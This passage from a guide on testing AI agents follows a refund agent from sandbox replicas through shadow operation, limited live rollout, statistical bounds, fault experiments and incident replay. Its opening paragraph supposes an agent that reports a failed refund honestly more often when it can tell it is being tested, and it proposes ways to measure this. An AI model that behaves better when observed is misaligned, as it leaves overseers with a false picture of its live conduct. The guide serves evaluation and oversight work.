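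The company can still check whether the cues affect its agent's behaviour. It could run the same failed refund in the current replica, in a version with the suspicious details fixed, and in a version where the agent is told it is being tested. If the agent reports the failure honestly more often when the test is more obvious, the replica's score probably overstates how honest the agent would be in production. If the rates are the same in all three, suspicion probably has little effect on the agent's behaviour in this task, unless all three versions share a cue that the company has missed.

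## How testing continues from the sandbox into live use

The company can't be sure from a good score in a replica how the refund agent will treat real customers. It can find out gradually by testing the agent in more realistic conditions and then giving it more power. Each stage should provide evidence that earlier ones couldn't, without risking more harm than the company can repair.

| Stage | New evidence | Harm that remains possible | What stops promotion |
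|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | How the agent handles whole tasks and chosen faults | None outside, if the isolation holds | A duplicate refund, or too many false claims |
| Near-production environment | Whether the agent works with the company's own software, versions and permissions | A real payment or email, if a connection leads to production | A connection nobody planned, or responses that differ from the replica's |
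| Shadow operation, which records proposed actions without executing them | What the agent would propose for today's real requests | Leaked customer data and extra load on live services | Too many proposals that reviewers judge wrong |
| A small share of live work with limited permissions | How customers and services respond to the agent's actions | Wrong refunds up to the permitted amount, and false promises | One serious harm, or an error rate above the agreed limit |
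| Wider release | Rare failures, busy periods and unusual customers | The same mistakes on a larger scale | A rise in errors, which sends the agent back to a smaller share |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for controllers that learn by trial and error. It allows full deployment only after the team has tested its monitoring and its rollback to an earlier version.

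The company should write down the conditions for promotion before it sees any results, because the people who judge the results often built the agent and want to release it. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) did this for a monitor that looks for invented content in an agent system's output. The first shadow run on production output exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed. After 26 clean days, the monitor went live and raised no alarms in 12 days. Wu had agreed in advance to report live precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined in that case, which made it harder to describe the lack of alarms as success.

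### Abnormal AI's near-production environments

Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself* describes how the cybersecurity company built the second stage for its coding agents. The agents submit more than 200 code changes a day, and passing unit tests doesn't show that a change works in a running service. Each agent therefore gets a "testbox", which runs the changed service in a near-production configuration with its own databases.

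The agents share one running base environment because copying the whole platform for every change would cost too much. Each testbox replaces only the service its agent changed. Some databases start as copies of a test installation, while others get synthetic records because the company doesn't want captured messages left in a sandbox. In one example, an agent added two fields to an interface that returns records. To test the change, the agent loaded four rows with known timestamps, called the real service, and checked every returned value and how the results were split into pages.

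Two components were instructed to use the testbox's database but connected to the wrong one. The connections worked, so nothing failed visibly. Abnormal AI now records which systems each testbox contacts so that it can compare them with the declared list. Developers of a refund agent would need to make the same comparison before its first trial payment.

The company counted over 3,000 testboxes in 30 days, and the median start-up time was 112 seconds in a sample of about 250 runs. These figures show heavy use, but the company doesn't report how many faults the testboxes caught. The testboxes test the code that agents write, not how an agent behaves towards a customer. The same kind of environment could be used to test a refund agent, with the shop's real order software and payments in test mode.

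### Why shadow operation stops at the first action

In shadow operation, an employee handles the water bottle return while the agent receives the same messages. The agent can look up the order and the policy, but when it asks to refund $54.04, the harness records the request instead of sending it. Reviewers can then check whether the amount, order and payment method were right.

In the notation used earlier for replicas, shadow operation records the request r but never produces the new state S′ or the output O. Testers therefore can't observe what the refund would have caused, such as whether the payment service would have timed out, whether the agent would then have paid twice, or how the customer would have replied to the agent's message.

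After a request that it does not execute, the harness can end the run, which leaves every later step untested. It can return a simulated confirmation, but the rest of the run then takes place in a replica. Or it can show the agent what the employee did, in which case the agent continues from the employee's action instead of its own. If a return normally involves opening a case, paying the refund and sending an email, the agent works under fully real conditions only until it asks to open the case.

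*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also argues for testing network-repair agents online because the quality of an action depends on how the system behaves after the change. It suggests starting with past incidents, where the agent queries real measurements but its actions are simulated.

Shadow operation suits a component that only reads and judges, such as Wu's monitor, much better than an agent that acts. Even that monitor had a fault in live mode, where its connection to the rest of the system silently did nothing. Agreement with the employee is also an imperfect measure of the refund agent, because the employee may be wrong when the two disagree. A reviewer should judge a sample of cases without knowing who proposed which refund.

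### A small share of live work

In the next stage, some of the agent's actions take real effect. The shop might give the agent 1% of refund requests, let it issue refunds of up to $20 and require a person to approve anything larger. The shop should choose the customers at random, because staff would probably pick easy requests and the results wouldn't apply to the rest. Staff serve a second random group as before, for comparison.

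Approval makes this stage safer, but the results then reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agent's. If reviewers stop 4 wrong refunds in every 100 the agent proposes, customers see none of those errors, but the agent would have made them if it worked alone. The company should therefore count rejected proposals as well as wrong payments before it removes the approval step.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends predefined stopping criteria for limited rollouts. For the refund agent, these would define who can stop it, which measurement triggers the stop and how quickly it must take effect. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* warns against using rollback for the first time during an incident. A rollback rehearsal should also cover the open cases, because restoring an earlier configuration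 can't reverse an action in the outside world, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Even after a quick rollback, somebody would still have to recover any money the agent had refunded by mistake.

### How teams evaluate deployed agents

The most useful independent evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review and 52% used a model as a judge, with many using both.

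Teams also limited the damage a failure could do. Some agents could only read production data and write reports for engineers, and others had to pass checks in a sandbox before their changes went live. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes there had less serious consequences and experts were available. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

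The sample is skewed towards teams with working systems and people in the researchers' professional networks, and practice may have changed since 2025. The study doesn't compare failure rates between teams that used different methods, so it doesn't show which approach works best.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a harmful action. If each run had a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

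p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula for controllers trained by trial and error, where 45 clean runs support an upper limit of 5% at 90% confidence. At 10,000 live runs a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful actions. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 100.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions this allows in 10,000 runs |
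|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every harmful action. If the tester ran 30 tasks ten times each, and every task always gave the same result, the 300 runs would count as only 30 and the bound would be 9.5%. If the grader misses half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to about 2%.

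Live requests must also resemble those in the test. If the test left out a kind of request that makes up a fifth of live requests, or 2,000 a day, 300 clean runs put no limit on the harm from those requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues more generally that such certificates for agents depend on assumptions that the audits don't test, about modelling and about the move to new conditions.

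Repeated attempts can make the bound meaningless. A developer might find a harmful action, apply a fix that does nothing, and start counting again. If the true rate stays at 1%, each fresh start has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 clean runs, so the developer will eventually succeed, after about 1,900 runs on average. The report has to include the failed attempts as well as the final clean series.

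*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely the next run is to produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate, developed for counting animal species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure had each appeared once in 300 runs, the estimate would be 2%. The paper's method instead gives an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop when the limit is low enough. The basic method needs tasks drawn from the same distribution as live work, though an extension handles known differences. The limit covers only new kinds of failure, so the developer still has to measure how often known ones recur.

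### Fault experiments in live systems

Once an agent does live work, its developers can still test whether it copes with faults. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Netflix's platform for automating such experiments. In the bookmarks experiment described earlier, the platform randomly puts 1% of users in the experimental group and 1% in the control group. It creates two small copies of the service that calls bookmarks, one for each group, and marks the experimental group's requests so that their bookmarks calls fail. In an example where the service runs on 180 servers, each copy runs on two.

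Netflix's usual measurements lagged by about five minutes, too slow to stop a harmful experiment. The platform therefore received separate counts of successful and failed video starts every second and ended the experiment automatically if it harmed customers too much. Experiments ran only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers could respond. All experiments together could affect at most 5% of a region's traffic, and none could run while Netflix was moving traffic away from a region in trouble. After each experiment, the platform stopped the faults and removed the extra servers.

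These limits also apply to the refund agent, but an automatic stop can't reverse a duplicate payment. It therefore seems sensible to limit live experiments to faults such as slow lookups, and to test lost payment confirmations only in a replica or in the payment service's test mode. Practitioners disagree about live experiments even for ordinary software. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering practice, found that several authors had reservations and that some accepted such experiments only if the team could control the fault injection.

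AWS recommends a cautious approach in its Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommendations for building agents. It advises injecting faults at least monthly in non-production environments and blocking a release when these tests fail. It also recommends quarterly "game days", on which staff practise responding to deliberate failures. The guidance promotes AWS's own fault injection product, and AWS presents no evidence that monthly tests reduce incidents or work better than another interval. A team that changes its agent every week would have good reason to test before each release.

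### A plan for a slow order lookup

Suppose the shop's order lookup normally returns a result within one second, and the harness stops waiting for a call after ten. The developers want to know what happens when the lookup is slow but still works. A customer who waits too long may write again, and if her second message starts another run before the first finishes, both runs may pay her. The numbers in this plan are examples, and a company should set its own based on what mistakes cost it.

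| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Customers wait longer, but each gets the right refund once and a truthful account of it |
| Fault | The injector holds every correct lookup response for 8 seconds, which stays below the time limit |
| Replica test | 300 different tasks drawn at random from past requests, each run with and without the delay from the same starting records |
| Simulated customer | Writes again whenever she has waited 20 seconds |
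| Load test | Ten trials at the shop's busiest rate, with the lookup slow for 15 minutes in each |
| Live test | 1% of customers with the delay and 1% without, refunds of up to $20, office hours only, until each group has 300 cases |
| Abort | An automatic stop at the live limits below, and one named person who can stop the test at any time |
| Rollback | Switch off the injector, pass open cases to staff, and compare every payment with its order |

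The live test starts only if the replica and load tests meet all the acceptance thresholds.

| Measure | How to measure it | Accept before live use | Live limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Payments for each return in the payment service's own log | 0 in 300 | Stop at the first |
| False claims | Messages about a refund that the log contradicts or doesn't support | At most 3 in 300 | Stop at the fourth, or at the first that costs a customer money |
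| Recovery time | Time from the end of the delay until the median refund takes no more than 10% longer than normal | At most 5 minutes in all ten load tests | Pass a case to staff if it is still open after 10 minutes |
| Correct refunds | Final records, compared with the runs without the delay | At most 5 percentage points fewer | Stop if 10 points fewer after 100 cases per group |

The recovery threshold provides the least certainty of these thresholds, because ten successful load tests still leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of a slow recovery. In 300 runs, the upper bound is 1% for the duplicate rate if there are no duplicates, and about 2.6% for the false-claim rate if there are three false claims. The difference in correct refunds would have a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points if a tenth of the task pairs gave different results.

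If the agent pays someone twice, the developers might allow only one active run per order or have the harness attach the same key to both payment requests. They should then test the change on 300 new tasks because, as Lonkar explains, tasks whose results guided a change no longer provide fresh evidence about the changed agent.

### From a live incident to a test case

After a live failure, the team can keep the case and test every later version of the agent on it. Rerunning the agent on the same request usually isn't enough to reproduce the failure, because the order has changed and the model may make different choices. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves part of this problem by recording the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision.

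In one of the six example incidents, a refund tool pays an amount based on the order's identifier, so order 5404 might lead to a refund of $5,404. The test replays the model's first response from the recording, which gives the tool the same wrong amount. The tool runs its new code in a sandbox, and the test passes only if the new limit blocks the payment. If the test also replayed the tool's response, it would return the old refund whether or not anyone had fixed the code.

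Chawla and Koul also checked the tests by making 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The tests detected 51 of them. None of the others let the recorded harmful action through, but most affected code or decisions that the recorded input couldn't test. Each incident covers only one input, so a team should add variants with other amounts, currencies and order numbers. The six incidents were built for the paper and used simulated models, so they show that the mechanism works for the software around a model, but not how well it reproduces a real model's mistakes.

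When the model made the mistake, the team has to rebuild the situation in the replica:

1. Save the conversation, the tool responses, the relevant records, and the versions of the model, prompt and harness.
2. Replace personal details with invented ones that stay consistent across all records.
3. Load the records as they were before the mistake, and inject the same fault at the same call.
4. Run the old agent until the failure appears, and note how often it does.
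5. Run the corrected agent often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for its success.

The number of runs in the last step depends on how often the old agent failed. If it failed in 30% of runs, a new agent that was no better would pass nine runs in a row less than 5% of the time. If the old agent failed in only 5% of runs, the team needs 59 clean runs to meet the same threshold. If the old agent never fails in the replica, the replica probably lacks whatever caused the incident, and a clean result for the new agent is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

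Abnormal AI similarly adds a check to its testboxes when a fault reaches production. Checks built this way mainly prevent the same faults from recurring. Wu's rules, drawn from past incidents, detected all six known cases in an offline test but none of four new patterns. The company still needs people to read a sample of live conversations.

### When real services change

A saved test case is reliable only while the replica matches the live system. If a payment service starts returning a different error, the agent can keep passing old tests while failing in live use. The team can watch for such changes by following the provider's announcements, comparing the structure of live responses with the replica's, and sending the service harmless test requests every day.

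| Change | What to check before the next release |
|---|---|
| A service adds, removes or renames a field | Repeat the conformance tests for that endpoint, then the tasks that use it |
| An error has new wording or a new code | Record it again, update the injector and repeat the fault tests |
| The shop revises its refund policy | Correct the expected outcomes, including those of old incidents |
| The model, prompt or harness changes | Repeat the ordinary tasks, the fault tests and the incident cases |

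A Chronicle test fails if a new version of the agent makes a recorded call more or fewer times than before, and the team then has to record the case again. Chronicle doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

Model updates need the same care as changes to a service. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running because newer ones could break its agent's workflow. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. Many of the researchers work at a start-up accelerator, so these companies may not be typical.

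Small losses can add up across updates. If the shop accepts a drop of up to two points in each release, five releases can lose ten points without failing any single comparison. Lonkar therefore proposes comparing each release with a fixed earlier version on the abilities that must not decline. The proposal is theoretical, and no experiment has tested it on a real agent. For the refund agent, the team would have to rerun that earlier version whenever it updates the replica, so that the comparison doesn't mix changes in the agent with changes in the test.
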